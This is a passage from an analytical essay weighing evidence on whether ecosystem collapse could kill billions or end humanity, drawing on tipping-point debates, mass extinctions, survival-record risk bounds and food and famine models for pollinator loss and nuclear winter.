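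Trade protects people from a single collapse, but it can also spread the damage, because replacing a lost harvest can put more pressure on the ecosystems that are left. By 1988 the Aral fishing enterprise was getting 3,420 tonnes of fish a year from other regions of Kazakhstan. Irrigation had already damaged the major lakes there, and inspectors found that the visiting fishermen were taking young fish against the rules. Newfoundland's crews turned to shrimp after the cod had gone, and in one fishing area the shrimp catch fell by about 60% between 2006 and 2010.

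### The dispute over a planetary tipping point

Barnosky and colleagues (2012), in *Approaching a state shift in Earth's biosphere*, argued that the living world could cross a tipping point, as a lake or a reef can. They noted that it had done so before, at the end of the last ice age and in the mass extinctions. The retreat of the ice transformed about 30% of the Earth's land surface, and people have already converted about 43% of it to farms and cities. Studies of small landscapes suggest that once people have altered 50% to 90% of the patches, the untouched ones change too. Barnosky and colleagues thought the same might happen to the whole planet, perhaps within a few generations.

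Brook and colleagues replied in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013). They argued that the world's land ecosystems could tip together only if they all came under similar pressure and responded alike, or if they were so closely connected that a change in one would spread to the rest. They thought neither condition held, because warming affects a desert and a rainforest differently and oceans separate the continents.

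Suppose the land consists of 1,000 regions, each of which collapses at its own level of warming between 1°C and 6°C. If these thresholds are evenly spread, 20 more regions collapse with every additional tenth of a degree, and the world as a whole changes gradually. If all the thresholds lie within the same tenth of a degree, all 1,000 regions collapse almost at once.

Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries*, objected that trade and migration have broken down the isolation on which Brook's argument partly depends. They added that nobody knows how a change in one region spreads to larger scales. The atmosphere also connects regions, since carbon from a dying forest warms every continent. These are good reasons not to rule out a planetary tipping point, but they do not show that one exists. Brook and colleagues have the stronger argument about a sudden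 worldwide flip, but it is much less comforting about the total damage. In the example, all 1,000 regions have collapsed by 6°C, whether together or one after another. A gradual decline mainly gives people more time to move, store food and change what they grow.

How much time they would have depends on how quickly large ecosystems change. Cooper, Willcock and Dearing (2020), in *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems*, compared 42 past collapses and similar abrupt changes. Bigger ecosystems took longer to change, but not in proportion to their size. In symbols, the duration *T* grows with the area *A* roughly as

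*T* ∝ *A*<sup>*b*</sup>, with *b* less than 1.

From this pattern they estimated that the Caribbean's coral reefs, which cover about 20,000 square kilometres, could collapse in 15 years, and the Amazon rainforest, which covers about 5.5 million square kilometres, in around 50 years. The Amazon is about 275 times as large but would take only a little over three times as long. Only four of the 42 cases were on land, so the estimate for the Amazon is a long extrapolation. It also applies only once a collapse has begun, and doesn't measure how likely one is to begin.

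Cooper and Dearing also co-wrote *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers* (2023), which used computer models of a lagoon fishery, the Easter Island community, a dying forest and a polluted lake. Adding more stresses brought collapse forward by 30% to 80%. Dearing said in *Catastrophic climate 'doom loops' could start in just 15 years* that a tipping point once forecast for 2100 might therefore arrive between 2038 and 2077. The models tested how early a collapse begins, so they neither confirm nor refute the earlier finding about size. They also treated each ecosystem separately, so they could not show one collapse setting off another.

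The Baltic Sea provides some field evidence that an ecosystem collapse can spread. *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance* describes how sticklebacks, a small prey fish, replaced perch and pike in bays along Sweden's coast. The change began near the open sea and spread towards the mainland over several decades, though only between similar habitats within the Baltic. It appears to sustain itself, because sticklebacks eat the young of perch and pike, which would otherwise eat them.

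### Reefs, the Amazon and the planetary boundaries

Coral reefs are the closest thing so far to a worldwide ecosystem collapse. Global Tipping Points (2025), a report by 160 authors, concludes that warm-water reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of warming and are dying on an unprecedented scale. Reducing overfishing and pollution would help them survive longer, but the report projects that they will be lost permanently unless the temperature falls back towards 1°C. Reefs come close to meeting one of Brook's conditions, since they are all sensitive to heat and the tropical oceans are warming together, so reefs can die worldwide without the damage spreading from one to the next. But they are a single type of ecosystem and cover less than 1% of the seabed.

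The report estimates that hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for their livelihoods. The number who would die if they lost those livelihoods could be far smaller, as it was in Newfoundland. But Newfoundland was part of a rich country that could pay people for years after they lost their work, and many of the people who live from reefs have no government that could do the same.

The Amazon as a whole has not yet passed its tipping point. The report warns that warming and deforestation together could cause widespread dieback before global warming reaches 2°C, and that more than 100 million people depend on the forest. A Reuters account of the report, published in the Annapurna Express as *Climate tipping points are being crossed, scientists warn ahead of COP30*, puts the threshold just beyond 1.5°C at current rates of deforestation. The British government has published dates by which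 it thinks such collapses could begin.

The broadest evidence for global danger comes from the planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on nine kinds of environmental change. Humanity has crossed seven of them: climate, the loss of living nature, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus, synthetic chemicals and, since 2025, ocean acidification. The ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their limits. Scientists set each boundary at the cautious end of the range in which they estimate serious damage might begin.

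Crossing a boundary therefore means leaving the range that scientists are confident is safe. It doesn't mean a collapse has begun, and it provides no estimate of deaths. World population has grown by more than 3 billion since about 1988, when the atmosphere passed the climate boundary of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. But some harm takes decades to appear, as it did with the reefs, so population growth so far is weak evidence that the next few decades will be safe.

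Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, criticised the framework on conservation grounds. They found no evidence that ecosystems fail at any particular worldwide rate of extinction, and feared that a limit would encourage governments to treat all damage short of it as harmless. Kareiva and Carranza's point that fertiliser run-off does local damage also counts against a single worldwide limit. Supporters reply that a boundary marks rising risk and need not coincide with a tipping point. That is a fair defence, but it means we cannot infer from the number of boundaries crossed that the biosphere is about to fail.

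The Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) warns that crossing several thresholds could cause "the rapid collapse of most ecosystems across the planet". The only source it cites for this is a 2011 article, which predates the exchange between Barnosky and Brook.

### Whether collapses stay local

The EcoResilience Initiative argues that collapses do not spread from one ecosystem to another. It notes that volcanic eruptions, the spraying of Agent Orange in the Vietnam War and mountaintop coal mining all destroyed ecosystems completely without destroying neighbouring ones. It adds that areas devastated in these ways tend to recover in 40 to 80 years.

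Those were mostly sudden, local shocks with healthy land around them. Such places recover in large part because seeds and animals can return from the surroundings. If the same heat or drought had weakened the surroundings too, far fewer could have returned. The group accepts that weakened ecosystems are probably more likely to collapse, and that repeated stress reduces their ability to recover.

The group's author also searched for the worst cases of ecosystem collapse, found six, and concluded, "None of these caused adjacent ecosystems to collapse?" (question mark in the original). One of the six is the Everglades in Florida, where rising seawater kills the mangroves, the sawgrass dies afterwards and the coast then erodes. The author discounts this case because salt water did most of the damage directly. Another is the Amazon, where clearing and warming dry out the forest and fires turn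 it into savanna. Both look at least partly like chains, in which one collapse causes the next. Chains are hard to identify partly because, when one ecosystem brings down its neighbour, observers may well record both as a single large collapse.

Even if none of the six spread, six is a small number. Suppose that each collapse had a 39% chance of setting off another. The chance of seeing none in six would then be

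(1 − 0.39)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty, so the sample cannot exclude even quite frequent cascades. This calculation treats the six as a random sample. The author was actually looking for the worst cases, which makes the result somewhat more reassuring, but the search was informal and the post asks readers to send in more examples.

The lack of any global precedent is also weak evidence against a cascade that kills everyone, because nobody would have survived to record one, however likely it was. But if worldwide cascades that killed a tenth or half of humanity had been common, survivors would have left traces of them, so the absence of such traces is evidence that they were rare under past conditions. Past populations, however, did not live with today's global warming or buy so much of their food from other continents, so the historical record is a better guide to local shocks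 than to a worldwide one.

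## What mass extinctions and human ancestry show about survival

Palaeontologists usually count five major mass extinctions, known as the Big Five, in the past 450 million years. All of them happened long before humans existed, but they are the closest thing to a test of whether a failing biosphere would kill large animals such as humans.

The usual threshold for a mass extinction is the loss of 75% of species in a geologically short time. Song, David Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, estimate that losses of marine animals exceeded that level in all of the "Big Five" extinctions. Kaiho (2022), in *Relationship between extinction magnitude and climate change*, gives lower estimates, with only the end-Permian extinction clearly above 75%. The number five is also partly a convention. *Forty years later*, a review of the fossil evidence, finds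 a continuum from the smallest extinctions to the largest, with no statistical gap between the Big Five and the rest.

The table gives Kaiho's estimates of the losses, and both estimates of how far the temperature of the sea surface changed.

| Extinction | Million years ago | Marine species lost | Land vertebrate species lost | Sea temperature (Song and colleagues) | Sea temperature (Kaiho) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
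| End-Ordovician | 444 | 68–77% | none existed | 8.4°C cooling | 7°C warming |
| Late Devonian | 372 | 42–69% | too few fossils | 5.2°C cooling | 5°C cooling |
| End-Permian | 252 | 80–86% | 97% | over 10°C warming | 10°C warming |
| End-Triassic | 201 | 70–73% | 70% | 7.4°C warming | 6°C cooling |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | 68–72% | 67% | 5.2°C cooling | 7°C cooling |

The asteroid that caused the end-Cretaceous extinction threw soot and sulphuric acid into the upper atmosphere, which dimmed the sun and cooled the Earth for about ten years. At the end of the Permian, huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia heated the oceans, made them more acidic and stripped them of oxygen, and the extinction took about 60,000 years. According to Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, most of the other mass extinctions also ended within tens of thousands of years and may have been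 faster than geologists can measure. In these cases the heat, cold or darkness killed animals directly as well as by destroying their food, so the death tolls overstate what ecosystem failure would do by itself.

### Whether humans resemble the victims or the survivors

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) points out that large bodies and slow breeding tend to raise a species' risk of extinction, while a wide range, a large population and a varied diet tend to lower it. Size mattered a great deal after the asteroid impact that wiped out all the dinosaurs except birds. Almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived, apart from crocodiles and their relatives.

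Humans are heavier than that and breed more slowly than nearly any other animal. But they live on every continent, eat almost anything and number 8.3 billion. The fossil record has no good parallel for a large land animal with that range and diet, so it doesn't show which group humans belong to. A wide range probably matters most, because a species survives if even one part of its range stays habitable.

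However, that part has to stay habitable. At the end of the Permian, some equatorial species escaped the heat by moving to cooler seas near the poles. According to *The great catastrophe*, a study of what caused the marine losses, these species survived into the next geological period and then died in a second wave of extinction. A human group that survived a first shock in a refuge could likewise die out in a second.

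Technology helps most against short disasters. Dinosaurs could not store food for a ten-year winter, burn fuel to keep warm or carry seeds to another continent. But stored food would be little use against thousands of years of heat, and survivors would have to live on whatever the altered land and sea could produce. Every other species of the genus *Homo* has died out, although several made tools and some used fire. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sudden cooling may have helped to kill several of them by shrinking and breaking up the areas where they could live. Our own species probably drove out some of the others. All these species had far smaller populations than ours has today and occupied much less of the world.

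*Homo sapiens* has survived one very large ecological change, which it helped to cause. Between about 50,000 and 5,000 years ago, mammoths, mastodons and many other big mammals disappeared from one continent after another, often soon after people arrived. Woodland spread where the animals had grazed, fire patterns changed, and fewer nutrients and large seeds moved across the land.

### The warming and carbon thresholds

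Luke Kemp bases his case for taking human extinction seriously partly on these ancient events. Of the writers who have tried to answer the question, he finds the science writer Mark Lynas the most convincing. Lynas concluded that warming of 5°C to 6°C or more could cause human extinction, and relied heavily on the end-Permian extinction as a precedent. Kemp supports this with two studies that give thresholds for mass extinction, one for temperature and one for carbon.

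Song and colleagues divided the past 450 million years into 45 intervals and compared the largest temperature change in each with the rate at which marine animals died out. Larger and faster changes went with more extinction (rank correlations of 0.63 for size and 0.57 for speed, where 1 would be a perfect match). In all of the Big Five mass extinctions, the temperature changed by at least 5.2°C, at more than 10°C per million years. They conclude that 5.2°C of warming at today's speed would probably cause an extinction of similar size, and that the world would warm that much by about 2100 under a scenario of heavy fossil fuel use.

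5.2°C is the smallest temperature change found in any of the Big Five mass extinctions, and both extinctions with that change happened while the Earth was cooling. The smallest *warming* that Song and colleagues link to one of the five is 7.4°C. Their temperatures come from the surface of tropical and subtropical seas, which warms less than the land. Kaiho calculates that 5.2°C there corresponds to about 7°C for the whole globe, and argues that a major marine extinction would take 9°C of global warming, which even the worst scenario doesn't reach before 2500. The threshold for land vertebrates is lower, at more than 7°C.

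Kaiho's analysis covers only six ancient crises, and the two studies disagree about whether the Earth was warming or cooling during two of the Big Five extinctions. With evidence this uncertain, neither threshold can be very exact. A single threshold may also be the wrong idea, because *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* suggests that the harm depends on the state of the climate system as well as the size of the shock.

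About 56 million years ago, a burst of warming raised global temperatures by 5°C to 8°C, and 30% to 50% of the species of foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) on the deep-sea floor died out. But Raia and colleagues report that comparatively few land animal species died out. Many mammals evolved smaller bodies, and early primates spread across the northern continents at about that time.

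Raia and colleagues nevertheless think the danger on land is greater now. The Earth is warming about ten times as fast as it did then, and farms and cities block the way for animals that need to move. They argue that people have therefore lowered the threshold, probably to less than 5.2°C. They seem right that it has fallen, but they don't estimate by how much. They report that if every country carried out its climate plans for 2030, warming would reach 2.3°C to 2.5°C by the end of the century, or possibly 2.8°C.

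The carbon threshold comes from the geophysicist Daniel Rothman, who compared past mass extinctions with disturbances in the carbon cycle. By Kemp's account, emissions would cross the threshold by 2100 in most official scenarios, and may have crossed it already, because the estimate is uncertain by 50% either way. Rothman thought the consequences would take around 10,000 years to unfold, so crossing the threshold would not mean that most species were about to die.

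Even if both thresholds are right and the world crosses them, humans wouldn't necessarily go extinct. A mass extinction that kills 75% of species leaves the other 25%, and humans might be among them. A species' survival depends on its traits and on what remains for it to eat, so humans' chance of surviving isn't simply 25%.

The same fossils give much more reason to worry about mass death. They show whether a species survived, but not how many of its members did. If a disaster killed 99.9% of humanity, 8.3 million people would be left, and a future palaeontologist would count *Homo sapiens* as a survivor. Mass extinctions are therefore good evidence that a large enough shock could kill billions, but poor evidence about whether it would kill everyone. Kemp concedes that researchers have no proven method for working out when a crisis would grow that far, and he says nobody knows whether ecological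 breakdown could end in extinction.

### Whether a sixth mass extinction has begun

Many biologists say that a sixth mass extinction is under way. This is disputed, partly because palaeontologists have no agreed definition of a mass extinction. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?*, a paper on the language of the biodiversity crisis, notes that one palaeontologist called the choice between one, three or five past events a matter of taste, and another identified as many as 64 possible mass extinctions.

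Few genera (groups of closely related species) are recorded as having died out recently. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 in the past 500 years. Most were mammals or birds. Only four were ray-finned fishes, 0.08% of the genera in that group, and one was an amphibian. Wiens and Saban were responding to a study that found that genera were dying out at an accelerating rate and warned that this endangered human survival. That study looked only at land vertebrates, which make up less than 2% of living species.

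However, biologists have never assessed most species, and a species can vanish before anyone describes it. Raia and colleagues cite an estimate, which allows for this, that up to 10% of all species have been lost since about 1500. They also cite a projection that about one species in six would be at risk of extinction under the highest warming scenario. *Forty years later* falls between the two sides. It describes the current rate of loss as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years, after the end-Cretaceous, but the total so far as very small.

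If 10% of species really have gone in 500 years, and the same share of the remainder went in every later period of 500 years, the loss would reach 75% after *n* periods, where

0.9<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.25, so *n* ≈ 13.

One of those periods has passed, which leaves about 6,000 years. If the rate rose fourfold, the rest would take about 1,500 years. The present losses could therefore be the start of a mass extinction that is still far from its end.

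For human survival the label matters very little, because a disastrous failure of harvests could come long before the total reached 75%.

### Toba and the ancestral bottleneck

Two events are reputed to have nearly driven our ancestors extinct. The better known is the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. It threw out roughly 20,000 times as much material as the Icelandic eruption that grounded European flights in 2010. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that Toba had caused a volcanic winter and reduced humanity to a small population. In one early climate model, the eruption cooled the globe by 8°C to 17°C.

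Later evidence points to much milder effects from Toba. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeologists have found that people at sites in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Others found evidence that people survived in India, much closer to the volcano. Baum (2022) reports in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that more recent modelling puts the cooling at less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. Most great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash at that time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues caution that a short, severe crash with a quick recovery could have gone undetected. Even so, the claim that Toba almost wiped out humanity no longer has much support. Raia and colleagues repeat it, but they cite only Ambrose's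 paper.

The other event is far older. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition* (Hu et al., 2023) uses the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate that the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. This is a statistical estimate of how many people passed on their genes. It leaves out children and any groups whose descendants later died out, so the number alive would have been larger.

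The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer disputed the claim, pointing to traces of early humans from about that time both inside and outside Africa, which are hard to reconcile with a worldwide crash. Yun Deng and colleagues later showed that a population history with no such bottleneck could explain the genetic data, and concluded that the crash was probably a statistical artefact. Their objection is more damaging because the genetic data were the main evidence for the crash.

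If the bottleneck did happen, humans came very close to extinction, but a tiny population survived for more than 100,000 years. Its survival would not show how likely such a group is to survive, or establish a minimum viable population, because groups that died out left no descendants with genomes to study.

### What two million years of survival imply

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of the human record to limit how high the natural risk of extinction can be. Suppose that the annual chance of extinction, *μ*, has always been the same. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years. To find the rate at which such a long survival would have had only one chance in ten, they solved

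*e*<sup>−2,000,000*μ*</sup> = 0.1,

which gives *μ* ≈ 0.00000115, or 1 in 870,000 a year. That is about 1 in 8,700 per century. It is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower. The limit depends on when one starts counting and on how unlikely a record one is willing to accept:

| Starting point | Years survived | Limit if survival had 1 chance in 10 | Limit if survival had 1 chance in a million |
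|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

The 870,000 figure measures the survival of a lineage, not of any one species. This is an obvious weakness, because most species of *Homo* died out in those 2 million years. But a separate check using individual species gives a similar answer. The median species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record. At a constant risk, that implies a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 890,000 a year.

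Survivorship bias is a more serious worry, since an extinct species leaves nobody to study its record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. If that step can happen at any time, the bias raises their limits by less than a factor of two. Suppose the true risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year and a species normally needed a million years to develop science. The few species that developed it before going extinct would have done so unusually fast, typically after only about 1,000 years, whereas humans have existed for at least 200,000 years.

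The argument fails if a species must exist for about 200,000 years before it develops science, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have been flexible. This is a good reply, but it rests on a judgement about how history might have gone.

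Baum objects that the record is weak evidence about modern societies. A solar storm would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but today it could disable power grids. A disease that once killed a single isolated band, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread around the world by air travel. Disasters large enough to destroy a civilisation might even have been fairly common over the past 200,000 years, since no civilisation existed for most of that time. The objection is persuasive for societal collapse but weaker for extinction, because the record does show that people without power grids or imported food can survive a great deal. It would become stronger if hardly anyone still knew how to live that way, and Baum imagines a future with no subsistence farmers.

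Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made dangers from their figure, which covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the period. Early humans faced droughts, eruptions and ice ages, but they never lived in a world where people had ploughed up much of the land, emptied many fisheries and warmed every ocean at once. The figure is still somewhat useful when people have made a natural danger worse. Anyone who claims that such a danger now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year would have to argue that human activity has raised that chance at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold if the tightest limit is right.

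The survival record is far too short to give a useful upper limit on the risk from wholly new dangers. People have put pressure on the whole biosphere at roughly the present scale only since about 1950. The same calculation with 76 years instead of 2 million gives an upper limit of 3% a year, and at that rate humanity would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of lasting another century. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the survival record alone cannot rule out any lower risk.

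## From failed harvests to deaths: what food models show

Because the survival record reveals so little about new dangers, researchers need models to estimate how many people failing ecosystems would kill. A complete model would have six steps:

1. Yield: how much less each field produces when pollinators, soil or water fail.
2. Total calories: how much food energy the remaining crops contain.
3. Trade: which countries can still buy food, and at what price.
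4. Distribution: who gets the food within each country.
5. Malnutrition: how many people get too little energy or too few vitamins.
6. Excess mortality: how many more people die than would have died anyway.

Most food models stop before estimating deaths, and several skip an earlier step. These gaps matter because a loss can shrink or grow at each step. For instance, imports may replace most of a failed harvest, or a small shortage may raise prices beyond what poor families can pay.

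### Losing the pollinators

Researchers have traced the effects of losing pollination further than those of losing any other ecosystem service. Smith, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of decreases of animal pollinators on human nutrition and global health*, cite an estimate that pollinators contribute to the yield of crops making up 35% of world food production. Most of these crops would still produce something without pollinators, so the loss of food would be less than 35%. Smith and colleagues calculate that losing every pollinator would cut the world's supply of fruit by 22.9%, nuts and seeds by 22.1% and vegetables by 16.3%. In the 32 countries that rely most on pollinators for energy, including the United States, only 5% to 10% of calories depend directly on pollination.

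The team then estimated the deaths in 156 countries. They assumed that people would replace the missing calories with cereals, roots and tubers, so people in the model die from worse diets rather than starvation. For example, if eating little fruit raised the risk of fatal heart disease by 10%, and the loss of pollinators pushed a fifth of the population into eating little fruit, deaths from heart disease would rise by 0.2 × 10% = 2%. Adding up such effects for several foods and diseases, they estimated 1.42 million extra deaths a year, a rise of 2.7%. Nearly all the harm came from heart disease, stroke, cancer and diabetes. Losing half of all pollination would cause about 700,000 deaths a year.

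At 1.42 million a year, the deaths would take about 585 years to add up to a tenth of today's population. The estimate could be too high, because it leaves out hand pollination, vitamin supplements and new crop varieties. It could also be too low, because it counts deaths from vitamin deficiency only among people who become newly deficient, and not among the 2.2 billion who already get too little vitamin A and would get even less. For the mass-death claim, the most important assumption is that people would replace the lost food with staples such as wheat and rice. They could not do this if those crops were failing too.

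In *Pollinator Deficits, Food Consumption, and Consequences for Human Health*, Smith, Mueller and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people already die because there are too few pollinators. For 63 crops, they compared actual yields with those on the best tenth of land in a similar climate. Earlier fieldwork on hundreds of farms suggested that a shortage of pollinators explains about a quarter of such gaps. If a typical orchard produces 6 tonnes where the best produce 10, better pollination would therefore add about 1 tonne. They then used an economic model to estimate who would have bought the extra food, and a health model to estimate how many deaths it would have prevented. They concluded that the shortage reduces the world's production of fruit, vegetables and nuts by 3% to 5% and causes 427,000 deaths a year.

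Low-income countries lose 26% of their vegetable production but suffer only about 9,000 of the deaths. This is because richer countries would have bought much of the lost food, and more of their people have the chronic diseases that it helps to prevent.

The figure of a quarter is the weakest part of the calculation. The true share could be anywhere from 5.5% to 45.4%, and the team applied the same share to every crop, although some crops need pollinators far more than others. This is the main reason their range for the death toll is so wide, from 86,000 to 691,000. They acknowledge that even this range is probably too narrow, because it leaves out most of the uncertainty in the trade model. One of the researchers told Mongabay, in *Pollinator declines linked to half million early human deaths annually* (2023), that the result gives a sense of scale, on the order of hundreds of thousands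 of deaths a year.

In a newer and more detailed study, *The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse*, Feuerbacher, Kempen and colleagues (2025) modelled the loss of all wild pollinators in Europe. European crop yields fell by 7.8%, but world crop production fell by only 0.3%, partly because farmers elsewhere planted more. The European Union went from net exporter to net importer of fruit and vegetables, and its extra demand left less for poorer regions. European farmers gained on average because prices rose by more than yields fell, while consumers paid more. The model estimates the supply of nutrients but, unlike the earlier work, does not estimate the effects on health.

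Timberlake, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *Pollinators support the nutrition and income of vulnerable communities*, followed 776 people in ten Nepali farming villages for a year, recording what they ate and which insects visited their crops. If all the local pollinators disappeared, the villagers' intake of vitamin A would fall by 21% and folate by 19%. Their calorie intake would be safer because much of it comes from imported rice and oil, but they have to buy those imports, and their farm income would fall by 44%. Losing pollinators could therefore cause hunger by making families poorer, even where the staple crops don't need insects, and this effect is left out of models in which people simply eat more rice.

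An earlier four-country study by Ellis, Myers and Ricketts (2015), *Do Pollinators Contribute to Nutritional Health?*, also estimated the risk of malnutrition but not deaths. It found that the share of people newly at risk ranged from zero to 56%, depending on the population and the nutrient.

| Model | Loss | Last step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | All pollinators, four countries | Malnutrition | 0–56% of people newly at risk |
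| Timberlake and colleagues | All local pollinators, ten villages | Malnutrition | 17% more people at risk |
| Feuerbacher and colleagues | Wild pollinators in Europe | Trade and nutrient supply | 3.7% less vitamin A in the EU |
| Smith and colleagues (2015) | All pollinators worldwide | Deaths | 1.42 million a year |
| Smith and colleagues (2022) | Today's shortage of pollinators | Deaths | 427,000 a year |

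### Several services failing at once

If the biosphere collapsed, people would lose other things they depend on along with pollinators. The best-known attempt to model several losses together is the World Bank's *The Economic Case for Nature* (2021), which combined a collapse of wild pollination, sea fisheries and timber from native forests. In the model, these losses made world economic output in 2030 about 2.3%, or $2.7 trillion, lower than it would otherwise have been. The model did not estimate deaths.

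Lost income doesn't reliably indicate how many people will die. Very poor people spend so little that a famine among them could leave world output almost unchanged, while a fall in luxury spending could reduce it by trillions without killing anyone. Feuerbacher and colleagues estimate that losing Europe's wild pollinators would cost 0.05% of world output. A similar loss of pollinators would take nearly half of the Nepali villagers' farm income.

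Economic models also tend to assume gradual change, whereas harvests can fail suddenly in several places. A 2026 sequel to the *Planetary Solvency* report by Trust and colleagues separates slow damage, such as soil loss and the decline of pollinators, from shocks, such as simultaneous crop failures and the collapse of fisheries. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the four main maize-producing regions, the chance of losing more than 10% of production is 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Much of that loss would come from heat acting directly on crops, so the estimate is only partly evidence about ecosystems. A 10% loss of maize is also far from enough to starve half of humanity. No published model seems to trace the failure of several ecosystem services through to deaths on that scale.

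### Famine after a nuclear war

The closest worked example of such a loss is a 2022 model of famine after nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. The researchers modelled six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They used a climate model to estimate the cooling, and crop and fishery models to estimate each country's food production. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on a minimum ration averaging 1,911 kilocalories a day.

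| Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the bombs | Change in world food supply in the second year | People without food | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | +13.5% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 52 million | −5.7% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 97 million | −17.4% | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 127 million | −28.1% | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 164 million | −36.7% | 2.5 billion | 37% |
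| 150 | 360 million | −77.1% | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries covered in 2010. They are based on the assumptions that all international trade in food stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead.

In the smallest war modelled, world food supply would rise by 13.5%, because people would eat grain that now feeds animals. Yet 255 million people would have no food, because their countries cannot grow enough for themselves and depend on trade. The modellers also estimated that if trade had stopped in 2010 without a war or any failed harvests, about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, would have had no food.

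With 47 million tonnes of soot, crop production would fall by up to half. The remaining food could still feed everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Without trade, 2.5 billion people would have no food. In the largest war, sharing could not save most people, because a 77.1% cut to the 2010 supply of 2,855 kilocalories per person a day would leave about 650, enough in total to keep roughly a third of people alive.

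The model ends with how food is distributed and does not estimate deaths. The modellers treat everyone left without food as someone who could die. Some assumptions make this toll too high. The model assumes that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody produces food in factories. Others make it too low. The model assumes that each government feeds as many people as possible by giving them exactly the ration they need and no food to those it cannot save, which no government has ever managed. It also assumes that farmers still have fuel and fertiliser and that irrigation water never runs short, and the crop model ignores any loss of pollinators.

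Famine after a nuclear war could kill billions of people, far more than some of the war's other environmental effects. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates more than 75,000 additional deaths from skin cancer in some scenarios.

Even the largest case would leave more than a billion people with food. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia could feed far more. Its wheat harvest would hold up, and wheat supplies almost half its calories once trade stops. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself in such a winter without imports. It excludes the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export because these would help only for a while. Both countries would probably receive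 many refugees, but the model gives no reason to expect everyone there to starve.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about how much soot a war would send there. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years. Smoke from recent forest fires in Canada and Australia reached the stratosphere, which supports the basic mechanism. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the famine model.

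*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own and left the question open. Its committee found that researchers know too little about how modern cities burn, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. The uncertainty accumulates at each step from the bombs to the food supply. The committee also thought that some earlier studies had assumed too many weapons. It suggested modelling a large war with 2,000 warheads, whereas the famine model's largest case uses 4,400.

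Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross attributes much of the doubt to the laboratories' interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. That might explain the disagreement, but it does not show how much soot would rise. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the question in 2027.

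The dispute over smoke matters less for ecosystem collapse. If the smoke estimates are too high, a war would starve fewer people than the table shows. But the later steps, which calculate how many people would have no food after a given loss, would still be useful for studying harvests that failed for another reason.

### Sudden darkness and slow decline

A nuclear winter would differ from ecological decline mainly in its speed. In the model, the war lasts a week and the worst cooling comes within two years. Even the 7% fall in crop calories after the smallest war would exceed any drop in world production since records began in 1961. Ecological damage usually builds up over decades. If harvests fell by 1% a year, they would take *n* years to fall by 60%, where

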